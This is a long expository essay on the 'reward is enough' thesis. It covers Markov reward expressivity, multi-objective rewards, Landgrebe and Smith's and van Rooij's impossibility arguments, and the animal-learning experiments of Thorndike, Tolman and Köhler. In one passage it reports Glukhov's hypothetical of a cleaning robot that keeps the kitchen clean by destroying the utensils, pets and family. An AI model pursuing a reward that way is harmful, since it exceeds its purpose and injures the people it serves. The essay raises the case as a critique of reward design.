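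Silver and colleagues acknowledge that programs trained to predict text had made great progress with language. They think prediction alone falls short because people use words to get things done. Understanding a warning helps people avoid harm, and being able to bargain for food or explain how to grow it helps them eat better. A new disease may call for advice that no existing text contains. On this view, speaking is a kind of action and listening a kind of observation. This plausibly explains why language brings rewards, but not how a child gets from a few useful words to a grammar.

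Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, restated the case after language models had become the most general AI systems. They conceded that machines can become competent at many human abilities by imitating people, but argued that machines would need their own experience to go far beyond that level. They want agents that keep learning for months or years. They argue that rewards should come from measured consequences, such as a user's heart rate or exam results, because an expert who judges actions in advance may not recognize that an unfamiliar one is better.

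Their leading example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with around 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through trial and error with software for formal proofs.

Silver and Sutton still think a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, but they acknowledge that users don't seem able to steer an agent that pursues one fixed reward. They suggest a reward that adapts to what the user asks for. If a user asked for help learning Spanish, for example, the reward would depend on Spanish exam results.

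### A goal that no simple reward can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined Sutton's hypothesis for Markov rewards, the kind reinforcement learning normally uses. A *Markov* reward depends only on the learner's current state, its action and perhaps the state that follows. In their setup, a designer, Alice, tries to convey a task to a learner, Bob, by choosing rewards. They proved that for some tasks Alice cannot succeed, because no Markov reward makes the behaviour she would accept score higher than all other behaviour.

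A small example shows why. Bob visits state A and then state B, and chooses left or right in each. Alice doesn't mind which he chooses, as long as he makes the same choice both times. She therefore needs left-left and right-right to score higher than left-right and right-left. Write B(left) for the reward for going left in B, and so on. Two of her requirements are:

- Left-left must beat left-right, so A(left) + B(left) > A(left) + B(right). This means that B(left) > B(right).
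- Right-right must beat right-left, so A(right) + B(right) > A(right) + B(left). This means that B(right) > B(left).

These cannot both be true, so no set of numbers works. Making later rewards count for less doesn't help, because it shrinks B(left) and B(right) by the same factor.

Ordinary tasks often have this form. A writer may use British or American spelling but shouldn't mix them. No fixed score for "colour" and "color" can express that rule, because the right choice depends on what the writer did earlier.

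Adding memory of Bob's first choice to the state removes the contradiction by splitting B into two states, "B after left" and "B after right". Alice can then give one point for going left in "B after left", one point for going right in "B after right", and nothing for anything else.

| Bob's choices | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
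| Right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Memory therefore widens the range of goals that a reward can convey, as well as helping a learner choose well. But it can also make learning harder. After 20 such choices there are over a million possible pasts, and a learner that treats each one as a separate state will seldom meet the same state twice. To spell consistently, the learner needs to remember only which spelling it began with, but it has to discover this.

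The theorem also doesn't prevent Alice from getting Bob to do something she accepts. If she rewarded left in both states, he would learn left-left, and she would fail only to convey that right-right is equally good. Similarly, if she would accept anything except right-right, she can find rewards that put the other three above it, but none that also make those three equal.

To see how often the problem arises, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours. In nearly every setting, no Markov reward could express some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so we can't infer from this how many human goals have the problem.

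Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient procedure that, given a full description of the environment, finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. This makes it harder to build a general learner, since its designer may not know which environment it will face.

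The theorem doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, because in their formal set-up the environment produces a reward that can depend on everything that has happened so far.

### When the reward hypothesis is true

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories, where a history is a record of everything the learner observed and did. They proved that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions, four of which come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

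- Completeness requires a verdict on any two options. You may prefer one or be indifferent, but you may not find them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity rules out preferences that go round in a circle. If you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you must prefer an apple to chocolate.
- Independence requires that shared alternatives make no difference. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
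- Continuity requires a break-even point. If the banana is your middle choice, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate must be exactly as good as a banana for certain.
- Temporal indifference, the new condition, concerns the effect of putting the same experience in front of two possible futures. This may leave your preference between them as it was, weaken it or wipe it out, by a factor that depends only on that experience. It may not reverse it.

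The four older conditions guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history, which no learner with a limited memory could keep. The new condition makes a Markov reward possible. Alice's task violates it, because the better direction in B is whichever one Bob took in A. Including Bob's first choice in the description of B removes the violation, because reaching B after going left and reaching it after going right then no longer share the same futures.

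Some reasonable human preferences also break the conditions. The economist Mark Machina described a mother who has one treat that she cannot divide between her daughter and her son. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If each outcome is worth 1 to her, the toss is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1, which is also 1. No rewards for the two outcomes can make the toss worth more than both of them, and her preference violates independence.

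The remedy is again to describe the situation more fully. If "the daughter got it after a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "the daughter got it", the mother can value the first more highly. But someone who is allowed to redescribe outcomes after seeing a person's choice can make nearly any choice fit the conditions.

Bowling and colleagues discuss the evidence that people often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and reply that a person's goals are different from how they behave in pursuing them. That is a fair reply when someone miscalculates the odds, but Machina's mother isn't making a mistake. Completeness is also doubtful, since some philosophers think that values such as justice and mercy cannot always be compared. The proof establishes which preferences a reward can represent, but only observation could show whether human preferences are of that kind.

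### Expressing a goal and learning to reach it

These theorems don't show how anyone learns to reach a goal, a question Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside. A reward can express a goal perfectly and still be useless for teaching it. In Turing's example, a child must guess the words of "Casabianca" and is hit for each wrong guess. The blows identify the poem exactly, since only the right words avoid them, but the child would never find it by guessing.

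A system can also maximise reward without having learned from it. A program that stored the best move for every position in tic-tac-toe would do so. Bowling and colleagues remark that a system able to achieve every goal would have to be maximising reward, at least implicitly. That would be true however the system acquired its abilities, including by copying people.

So even if every human goal met the five conditions, this would show only that a reward signal could, in principle, define the right problems for a learner. It would support neither the weak nor the strong form of the thesis that intelligence is trial and error with memory. To find out whether people learn from such signals, researchers have to study people as they learn.

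### Several goals at once

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward may be enough for knowledge, learning and imitation. They object to it as a general account because animals and people pursue several conflicting goals, such as eating, avoiding pain and keeping friends. They point out that the usual way to combine goals, a weighted sum, can never select certain compromises.

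Suppose a diner scores three dishes for taste and health. The fried dish gets 10 for taste and 0 for health, the greens get 0 and 10, and the stew gets 4 and 4. If taste and health each have a weight of one half, the totals are 5, 5 and 4. Any other split of the weight raises either the fried dish or the greens above 5 and leaves the stew at 4. A diner who cares most about the weaker of the two scores would choose the stew, but no weighting gives it the highest total.

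A single reward can also be defined without weights, as the lower of a dish's two scores. The dishes then get 0, 0 and 4, so the stew is chosen. This works for one meal but can fail over two days. Fried food followed by greens gives totals of 10 and 10, while two stews give 8 and 8, so a diner who judges the two days together should prefer the first plan. But the daily rewards add up to 0 for that plan and 8 for the stews. To rank the plans correctly, the reward has to depend on running totals, which again requires memory.

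Some preferences cannot be expressed even this way. Vamplew and colleagues mention *lexicographic* orderings, in which one goal always comes first. For example, a driver might refuse any extra risk of death, however much time it would save. Such an ordering violates continuity, and in general no single number can represent it. However, people who say they have such preferences still take small risks for minor benefits, such as driving to see a film, so these orderings may be less common than people claim.

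Vamplew and colleagues think sophisticated conversation also needs several goals, because a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. But trust matters largely because of its later effects, so a learner that maximises its long-run total reward has a reason to protect that trust.

They also consider whether an agent with one overall reward would develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced hunger and thirst. They don't deny this possibility, but they think it more practical to build in several rewards from the start. Their best argument is that an agent trained only on a total can't tell how much each goal contributed to it, so it has to relearn when its priorities change, while an agent with separate scores can adjust almost at once.

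### What designers build in

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat calls the claim that reward is enough "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He argues that its supporters mainly repeat that known solutions are consistent with it. The successes they cite also depend on assumptions that people built in. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, gaining one point for a win and losing one for a defeat. But people had already specified the game for it, as with tic-tac-toe and backgammon, and nobody specifies everyday life in this way.

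Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, makes a similar point using Silver and colleagues' example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They expect the robot to learn to recognise utensils, handle them and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. Someone has to impose constraints to prevent this and revise them whenever a new pet or a toddler arrives.

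Silver and colleagues can easily answer the general complaint, since they too allow for built-in knowledge. The robot is a harder case for them, because a designer who tries to list everything it must not do faces the same endless exceptions that writers of rules for everyday life failed to cover. They suggest that human feedback can handle goals of the kind "I'll know it when I see it". This spares the designer from writing a complete list, but people can give feedback only on what they have seen. A reward can express a ban on hurting children, but a robot that learned only by trial and error would have to break the ban to learn it.

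### Is it behaviourism again?

Behaviourism, a school of psychology influential in the first half of the twentieth century, explained behaviour by an organism's history of stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Glukhov argues that "reward is enough" is a narrower version of the same theory, with states, actions and rewards in place of the old terms. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison and replied that a reinforcement learner can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that behaviourists never denied that inner states exist, but thought them secondary.

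The best reply is that inner states are not secondary in reinforcement learning. Bob cannot be consistent on purpose unless he remembers his first choice, and a learner that has built a model of its surroundings can plan a route it has never taken. Even if the newer theory resembles behaviourism, that doesn't make it false.

The two share a weakness, which is that a supporter can invent a suitable reward after the event. Glukhov mentions literature, for which writers can give up a great deal and get little in return. Saying that writing is its own reward explains nothing unless we can detect the satisfaction independently of the writing. The linguist Noam Chomsky raised a similar complaint against B. F. Skinner's behaviourist account of language.

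### Evolution as trial and error

The same difficulty appears on a larger scale when evolution counts as trial and error. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success, as one possible reward signal, can explain the brain a baby is born with. Learning from internal rewards may then explain how that brain becomes an adult one. Critics can object that this makes the claim untestable. If a child needs practice to acquire an ability, the credit goes to learning, and if not, it goes to evolution, so no observation of children could count against the claim.

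One reply is that the claim was meant as a thought experiment, not a prediction. Course slides from McGill University present it as a way to explore whether the pursuit of reward could be a single formulation of the whole problem of intelligence. On that reading, the claim deserves credit if it helps people build better machines, but it isn't evidence about how humans became intelligent.

A stronger reply is that the conjecture about machines can be tested by seeing whether a machine acquires the ability, if the builder states the reward, the environment, the built-in knowledge and the amount of practice in advance. Otherwise, a defender can always blame a failure on an environment that wasn't rich enough.

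For humans, the claim becomes testable only if we distinguish evolution from learning. Both try variations and keep some of them, but they differ in ways that matter here.

| | Learning by trial and error | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| One trial | One attempt at a task | One lifetime |
| What a failure changes | What the same individual does next | Which genes become more common |
| Where the result is kept | The individual's memory | The genes of later generations |

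Natural selection also provides very coarse feedback. An animal's number of surviving offspring depends on everything it did and a good deal of luck, so one can't tell from it which action was the mistake. Glukhov denies that evolution maximises anything. Much genetic change doesn't affect fitness, and he regards reproduction as necessary to evolution but not its goal. Silver and colleagues describe evolution as maximising fitness only "at an abstract level", which is consistent with much of this. Vamplew and colleagues add that animals pursue food, warmth, company and sex, which tended to help their ancestors reproduce, rather than reproductive success itself.

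If evolution counts as trial and error, the strong form of the thesis amounts to little more than the claim that human abilities arose from variation, selection and learning, which few biologists would dispute. If "trial and error" covers only a person's own attempts within their lifetime, the thesis could be false. Newborn babies, without any practice, close their fingers around an object that touches their palm, so trial and error in this narrower sense doesn't explain this first piece of hand control.

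## Arguments that human intelligence cannot be reproduced by machine

The 1955 proposal for the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, quoted in Rapaport's *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Two groups of critics doubt that anyone will. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue from physics that no mathematics can describe a human mind well enough. Iris van Rooij and other cognitive scientists argue from computer science that learning to behave like a human from examples would take an impossibly long time. If Landgrebe and Smith are right, no amount of trial and error would give a machine human intelligence, whatever kind of memory it had.

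### Landgrebe and Smith's argument in steps

Landgrebe and Smith make their case in several works, chiefly their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. An intelligent organism responds suddenly and fittingly to a situation that is new to it, without trial and error.
2. Definitions of intelligence as the pursuit of reward miss this, and are too weak even for insects.
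3. To build a machine with human intelligence, engineers would need a mathematical model of the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and the mental abilities it supports) that predicts its behaviour well enough to copy it.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system, like the weather, and it acts in a world full of other complex systems.
5. No mathematics can model a complex system well enough.
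6. General machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

They don't deny that machines can be very useful at particular tasks.

### Scheler's definition

The definition comes from Max Scheler, a German philosopher of the 1920s. According to Landgrebe and Smith in *Sam Harris and the Myth of Machine Intelligence*, Scheler thought of intelligence as an organism's capacity, due to its physical makeup, to adapt to new situations at any moment. The resulting action serves the organism's goals, is new to it, and doesn't come from training or repeated attempts. In birds and higher mammals the goals are always instinctive. Humans can also think abstractly and plan, which allows them to live in submarines and in outer space.

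Scheler's definition rules out the thesis that intelligence is trial and error with memory, but only by choice of words. If Carnap was right about definitions, we should ask whether Scheler's is useful, and that depends on what "untrained" means. Landgrebe and Smith think no machine could answer a heckler with a witty reply. A speaker who does so may never have met that heckler, but has spent decades talking to people. If "untrained" means only that the speaker hasn't practised this reply, a machine could also qualify after any amount of trial and error, provided it then coped with something new. Tesauro's backgammon program chose good moves in positions it had never seen. If "untrained" means that nothing learned earlier contributed, hardly anything an adult does counts as intelligent.

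The word "suddenly" is also a problem. Thurstone thought that people redesign their responses through imagined trial and error. Someone who sits still for a minute and then does the right thing may have rejected several plans, but an observer would see only the sudden success.

### Reward and the intelligence of insects

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, criticise Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence. They say its symbol for an environment, μ, is static and can't capture a predator that watches its prey and follows it from place to place. They also say that a running total of rewards can't reproduce the irregular way rewards reach even a fruit fly. Finally, they point out that programs that learn from reward don't adapt as ants or termites do when they colonise a house.

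The objections to the formula itself are weak. The symbol μ stands for a whole program that can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it can represent fleeing prey and irregular rewards. Legg and Hutter do assume that a computer program could describe the environment, and Landgrebe and Smith deny that one could describe nature. But that denial is the same claim they make about complex systems, so the objection can't independently support it. The failure of existing programs to behave like ants is a limitation of those programs and doesn't count against the definition.

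Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper uses the roboticist Rodney Brooks's definition of intelligence instead of Scheler's. Brooks wanted a robot that could move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to stay alive and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith chose this definition because it sets a low standard. They argue that if engineers can't match an ant, engineers can't match a person either. This doesn't follow for every ability, since a program can check a proof without being able to find food. Brooks's definition also doesn't mention language or logical thought.

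### Why complex systems are hard to model

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, such as toasters, steam engines and the solar system, whose behaviour engineers and physicists can predict from known equations.

A logic system has a fixed *phase space*, the set of all the states it could be in, with one dimension for each variable. A complex system can acquire new variables, as when a child learns to swim or someone coins a word, and a model built on the old variables may then fail.

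A logic system is also *ergodic*, which means that over a long period it spends time in each region of its phase space in proportion to the region's size. Gas molecules in a sealed container behave this way, so a physicist can predict the effect of heating the gas without tracking individual molecules. Children in a playground are not ergodic, because the patterns in their play can change at any time and for any number of reasons.

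Context matters too. A car works much the same way on any road it was made for, but animals may behave quite differently in new surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith's book adds further properties, including chaos, where tiny differences at the start lead to large ones later. They say that predicting a brain would require measuring its neurons far more finely than any instrument can.

They conclude that learning from data also fails, because samples of a complex system's past behavior don't represent its future behavior. A self-driving car, for instance, may meet a low-flying flock of birds just as a child runs into the road after a ball.

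But a process can lack ergodicity and still be easy to model. Suppose a gambler starts with £100, and each coin toss either raises his money by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a toss. Yet one head and one tail leave a gambler with £90, so nearly everyone who plays for long enough ends up with almost nothing. The average over gamblers doesn't show how one gambler will fare over time, but a few lines of code model the game exactly.

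Landgrebe and Smith's case therefore has to rest on many such properties occurring together. The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, accepts for the sake of argument that no computer can model some systems of this kind well enough, but adds that approximations often suffice. The equations for several bodies that attract one another generally have no exact solution, but NASA has brought back samples from an asteroid 200 million miles away.

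### Simon on coping and copying

According to one of the two arguments Simon finds in Landgrebe and Smith's work, the human brain isn't a computer because people can cope with complex systems and computers can't. Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer would need accurate models of these systems, and that such models are impossible.

Simon objects that "cope" can mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model would, people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three in the afternoon a month from now, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. If "cope" means getting by with rules of thumb, people do cope, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too, so it doesn't need accurate models either.

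The other argument is that if brains are complex systems, no one can build a model that will always make the choices a particular person would make. Simon accepts this, but thinks a machine could have human-level intelligence without duplicating anyone. In the same way, meteorologists can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes do, even though they can't say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit. He also compares such a machine with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

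He also points out that artificial neural networks are unpredictable in much the same way. Without knowing the exact strengths of a network's connections, nobody can build a copy that will always make the same choices. So unpredictability doesn't distinguish brains from computer programs.

The comparison with music shows that an imperfect copy may be good enough, but not that it will be. To know whether a simulated mind keeps what matters, we would have to know which features of intelligence matter, and that is disputed.

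### Rapaport on two kinds of impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, in the way that some tasks are provably impossible for a computer. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks for a program that can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. Assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no proof of this kind in their book, but many examples of things that nobody currently knows how to model.

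Landgrebe and Smith expect mathematicians to discover new kinds of model, but they think one that could handle complex systems would require a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus. They say the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled this out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, and that the opinion of great physicists is not a proof.

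Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith ask for too much accuracy. They want a self-driving car to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. He thinks it is better to ask whether such cars would have fewer serious accidents in total, even if they had some that people would avoid. He adds that a useful model has to leave things out, since a balloonist who tracked every atom of gas would be worse at flying.

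This is a good answer to the claim of impossibility, but the lack of a proof that machines can't reproduce human intelligence is weak evidence that they will. In 2022, Rapaport concluded only that nobody knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI should fail.

### Landgrebe and Smith's answer

Landgrebe and Smith replied to their critics in 2024 that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said we don't understand how even a parrot deals with a situation it has never met, so we have no idea how to imitate it even approximately. Rapaport had asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they replied that the blood vessels that supply the brain are full of it. That reply does not explain what turbulent blood flow has to do with thinking.

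Landgrebe and Smith agreed with Simon that the argument about coping is flawed, but said that it was his argument and not theirs. That is fair as far as the brain is concerned. In their 2021 paper, however, they argue that a machine would have to cope with an environment full of complex systems, and that it can't because nobody can model them. If people cope without accurate models, as Landgrebe and Smith now seem to allow, the lack of such models doesn't show that a machine can't cope. They could answer that people cope because, unlike computers, they are complex systems themselves, but they would then need to show that coping depends on being a complex system.

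Landgrebe and Smith also argue that a machine can produce output resembling that of a complex system without being a complex system. They explain translation software this way, calling it a close enough approximation to part of what human language produces. Engineers built it by training a program on examples, without a mathematical theory of the brain, and the resulting program is an exact mathematical object. Landgrebe and Smith accept all this, so the dispute is about how much of human ability such approximations can cover.

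Landgrebe and Smith also do not think that a machine's intelligence could evolve. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, people should be able to produce it too. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody knows how to give a machine an organism's drive to survive or how to imitate the pressures that shaped it. This is a real difficulty for anyone who attributes our abilities to evolutionary trial and error, though it matters less if engineers can supply by other means what evolution supplied.

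### Learning from data as an intractable problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, think it useful to regard human cognition as a form of computation, but they claim that obtaining such a computation by learning from data is *intractable*, meaning that the time needed grows explosively with the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take about 40,000 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

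Their theorem concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has a source of examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it. She wants to find a program, no longer than some limit, that beats chance at behaving as a person might. Suppose a remark has 1,000 possible replies, of which a person might give any of 10. A program that answers at random succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and hers has to do only slightly better. Her method for finding the program may also fail on most attempts. This low standard makes the result stronger, because if meeting it is intractable, meeting a higher standard would be too.

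The proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied. Given strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to tell whether some short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than chance. If Dr Ingenia had a fast way of learning from any source of examples, she could try it on these strings. She could conclude that the labels follow a rule if it produced a program that beat chance, and that they don't if it repeatedly failed. But Hirahara's work shows that, under an assumption most computer scientists accept but nobody has proved, this problem has no fast solution, so she can't have such a method.

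The theorem's weak point is that it covers "any source of examples" a computer could generate quickly. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that human behaviour is far more regular than such a source has to be. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. If the proof worked for human behaviour, the same mathematics would also show that no machine could learn to label photographs correctly, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Yet in 2012 a neural network learned to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large public collection, with good accuracy.

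The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every rule, which computer scientists already knew. Turing offered his Manchester program as an example of a rule that is hard to discover, and Guerzhoy's examples are cryptographic functions, which engineers design so that nobody can work backwards from the output. Human behaviour may still be easier to learn, just as some kinds of logical puzzle are hard in general but always easy when restricted to a certain type.

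One way to defend the theorem is to argue that people can carry out any procedure, including encryption, so some of their behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out any procedure in their heads, because working memory is limited. They can use pen and paper, but if the examples include the written working, learning may become easier. Leaving a secret key out of the examples would make the task impossible, but also uninteresting.

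Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, gives a more careful version of the theorem, in which such learning is hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers would have to say which assumptions make it possible. Guerzhoy can give one for photographs, since the network that succeeded had a structure suited to natural images, but nobody knows whether any structure suits human behaviour as a whole.

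### Do these arguments need a specification?

Landgrebe and Smith call a model adequate if its errors don't stop it from meeting its requirements. To claim that no adequate model of human intelligence is possible, they have to say what the requirements are. But they also say that we don't know at all how brains produce intelligence.

They don't need a full specification of human intelligence to argue that machines cannot reproduce it. They compare machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which a physicist can rule out without seeing a design because it would break a law of physics. Similarly, it would be enough to name one thing that human intelligence requires and no computer can have. They propose complexity. They give reasons to think that brains are complex systems, but not that talking, reasoning or using one's hands well depends on that complexity. To show that, they would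 need the kind of account of these abilities that they say nobody has.

As Guerzhoy points out, van Rooij and colleagues need a mathematical description of human behaviour, because a proof has to define its subject. A partial description would be enough if it included something that people commonly do and that no fast method could learn. Van Rooij and colleagues don't say that such a description is impossible, but van Rooij has also helped to show how hard it would be to find. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a proof by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two others that inferring the process behind observed behaviour is intractable even with complete, error-free data, and in some cases impossible for any computer. But the proof is about the general task, and human minds could be among the easier cases.

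### What the arguments predict

In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith made testable predictions: no machine will get by in natural surroundings as an ant does, a chatbot trained on recorded conversations will soon fail in a way that no person would, and no such chatbot will ever converse spontaneously over a long period. At the time, they could point out that chatbots still struggled to book a flight. Chatbots have since improved a great deal, but in 2024 Landgrebe and Smith said that ChatGPT had changed nothing, because it could respond only to prompts about its training material.

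Landgrebe and Smith also doubted that anyone could collect adequate training data for a self-driving car in the dense traffic of downtown San Francisco or on the mountain roads around Lake Tahoe. Since 2024 Waymo has offered rides in driverless cars to the general public in San Francisco, one of their own examples. The cars keep to a mapped area and can get advice from remote staff, so the service doesn't show that a car could cope anywhere.

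Landgrebe and Smith also defend their position by refusing to infer intelligence from output. When one critic suggested that the outputs of current systems were getting close to showing intelligence, they answered that these systems only compute what training has fitted them to compute. Someone who takes this view can accept any performance by a machine and still hold that machine intelligence is impossible, but that claim then no longer predicts what machines will be unable to do.

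Van Rooij and colleagues predict that AI systems in the near future will be "at best decoys" of human thought. If their theorem applied to human behaviour, it would imply something stronger, that no feasible training could produce a program even slightly better than chance. But programs that predict the next word in human writing have beaten chance for decades. A defender could reply that the theorem is about growth, so success with short or familiar situations doesn't refute it. In that case, the computation needed for training should rise explosively as situations become longer and more varied, which researchers could measure.

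The theorem also covers only a learner that receives examples, not one that chooses its own trials and may need far fewer of them. Someone looking for the one switch among 1,000 that controls a lamp can find it in ten tries by flipping half of the remaining candidates each time, but may have to watch hundreds of flips if they can only observe other people flipping one switch at a time.

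## Laboratory experiments on how people and animals learn from reward

Since the 1890s, psychologists have studied learners that choose their own trials. They began with animals, which cannot understand an explanation of the task, and later gave people equally simple problems.

### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

In the 1890s most evidence about animal minds came from anecdotes. Edward Thorndike, a 23-year-old graduate student, distrusted them because, he wrote, nobody notices the hundreds of times dogs get lost, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers becomes a story. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), he replaced the anecdotes with an experiment that anyone could repeat.

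Thorndike put a very hungry cat in a box about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food in sight outside. In one box, a wire loop hung six inches above the floor, and a cat could open the door by clawing the loop, biting it or rubbing against it in a certain way. Thorndike timed the escape and repeated the trial until the time was short and steady. If a cat failed for long enough, he took it out without feeding it.

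Thorndike's cats scratched and bit at everything until they happened to work the loop that let them out. Over later trials they escaped faster, but the improvement was gradual and uneven. Thorndike reasoned that a cat that had understood the loop would have escaped quickly every time afterward. Clark (2019), in *Comparative Psychology and the Objectification of Mind*, argues that the experiment established the learning curve as the method of functionalism, the school of psychology that studied what mental processes are for.

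In 1911 Thorndike stated the *law of effect*, which Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* quotes in full. If satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Under this law the animal does not need to expect food, because food only strengthens the bond between seeing the box and making the movement.

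Thorndike added a *law of exercise*, under which repeating a response also strengthens it. According to the text reproduced by Classics in the History of Psychology, he thought these two laws explained all learning. Around 1930, however, he had people repeatedly draw lines of a set length with their eyes closed, without telling them how close they came. They didn't improve, and he concluded that repetition alone teaches very little. He also came to think that punishment weakens a response much less than reward strengthens it.

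Critics complained that the law of effect is circular. If "satisfying" means only "whatever strengthens a response", the law reduces to the claim that whatever strengthens a response strengthens it. In 1950 the psychologist Paul Meehl quoted a partial answer. Food that strengthens one response in one animal also strengthens other responses in other animals, so an experimenter can show in one task that food is a reward, then predict its effect in another. Supporters of "reward is enough" risk inventing a suitable reward after the event. The same test would help them, though it is harder to apply to writing a novel than to responses rewarded with food.

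In at least some puzzle boxes, the observer influenced the animal, although Thorndike believed that his method prevented this. In a famous series of experiments in the 1940s, cats escaped by touching a rod, and the experimenters marvelled at how exactly each cat repeated its own movement. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard showed that cats rub against such a rod even without a reward when they can see a person, because that is how cats greet.

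### Tolman's rats

In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested the theory that reward strengthens responses. If that theory is right, an animal should learn nothing useful from exploring without reward. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze of 14 junctions once a day. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found food and kept making many errors. The third found food only from day 11, and its errors dropped sharply on day 12, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows.

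Tolman concluded that these rats had been learning the layout all along but had no reason to show it until there was food. He called this *latent learning*. Ormrod (2008) draws the usual conclusion that reinforcement may matter less to learning than behaviourists supposed, and that learning need not change behaviour immediately.

The result is also a problem for the learner in the tic-tac-toe example, which passes the effect of a result back one position per game. In a maze with 14 junctions, food on day 11 would change the value of only the last junction. Its effect would reach the first junction on the fourteenth rewarded run, on day 24. Some versions of reinforcement learning avoid most of this delay by updating every choice on a run at once. But after a single rewarded run, they would also credit the wrong turns the rat made that day. A learner with a map avoids this problem because it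 only has to add the food to the map.

Later psychologists ran dozens of variations, and the results depended partly on how hungry the rats were. One objection is that being taken out of the maze when they reached the end was itself a reward for the "unrewarded" rats. This would explain why their errors fell a little over the days, but it is harder to explain the sudden drop on day 12 this way. Psychologists often credit Tolman's 1948 paper on "cognitive maps" with moving their field from behaviour to inner representations, but Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this reading badly distorts his theory.

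Reinforcement learning can account for latent learning if the learner has a model of its surroundings. Researchers call this *model-based* learning, and they call learning without such a model *model-free*. Thorndike's law describes model-free learning, but Tolman's experiments suggest that rats also use a model.

### Köhler's apes

Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist, spent the First World War at a research station on Tenerife, where he set problems for chimpanzees. He hung a banana out of reach and left boxes nearby, or put the banana outside the bars beyond the length of any stick. He chose problems whose parts the animal could see, and criticised Thorndike for hiding the workings of his puzzle boxes from the cats.

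His best-known subject, Sultan, had two hollow canes, each too short to reach the banana. He tried for over an hour and failed, even with a hint from Köhler, who put a finger into the end of one cane. Later, according to the keeper, Sultan was playing with the canes when he happened to hold them end to end. He pushed the thinner one into the thicker, ran to the bars and pulled in the banana. Köhler called such solutions *insight*. They came suddenly, as a whole, and the animal could usually repeat them at once.

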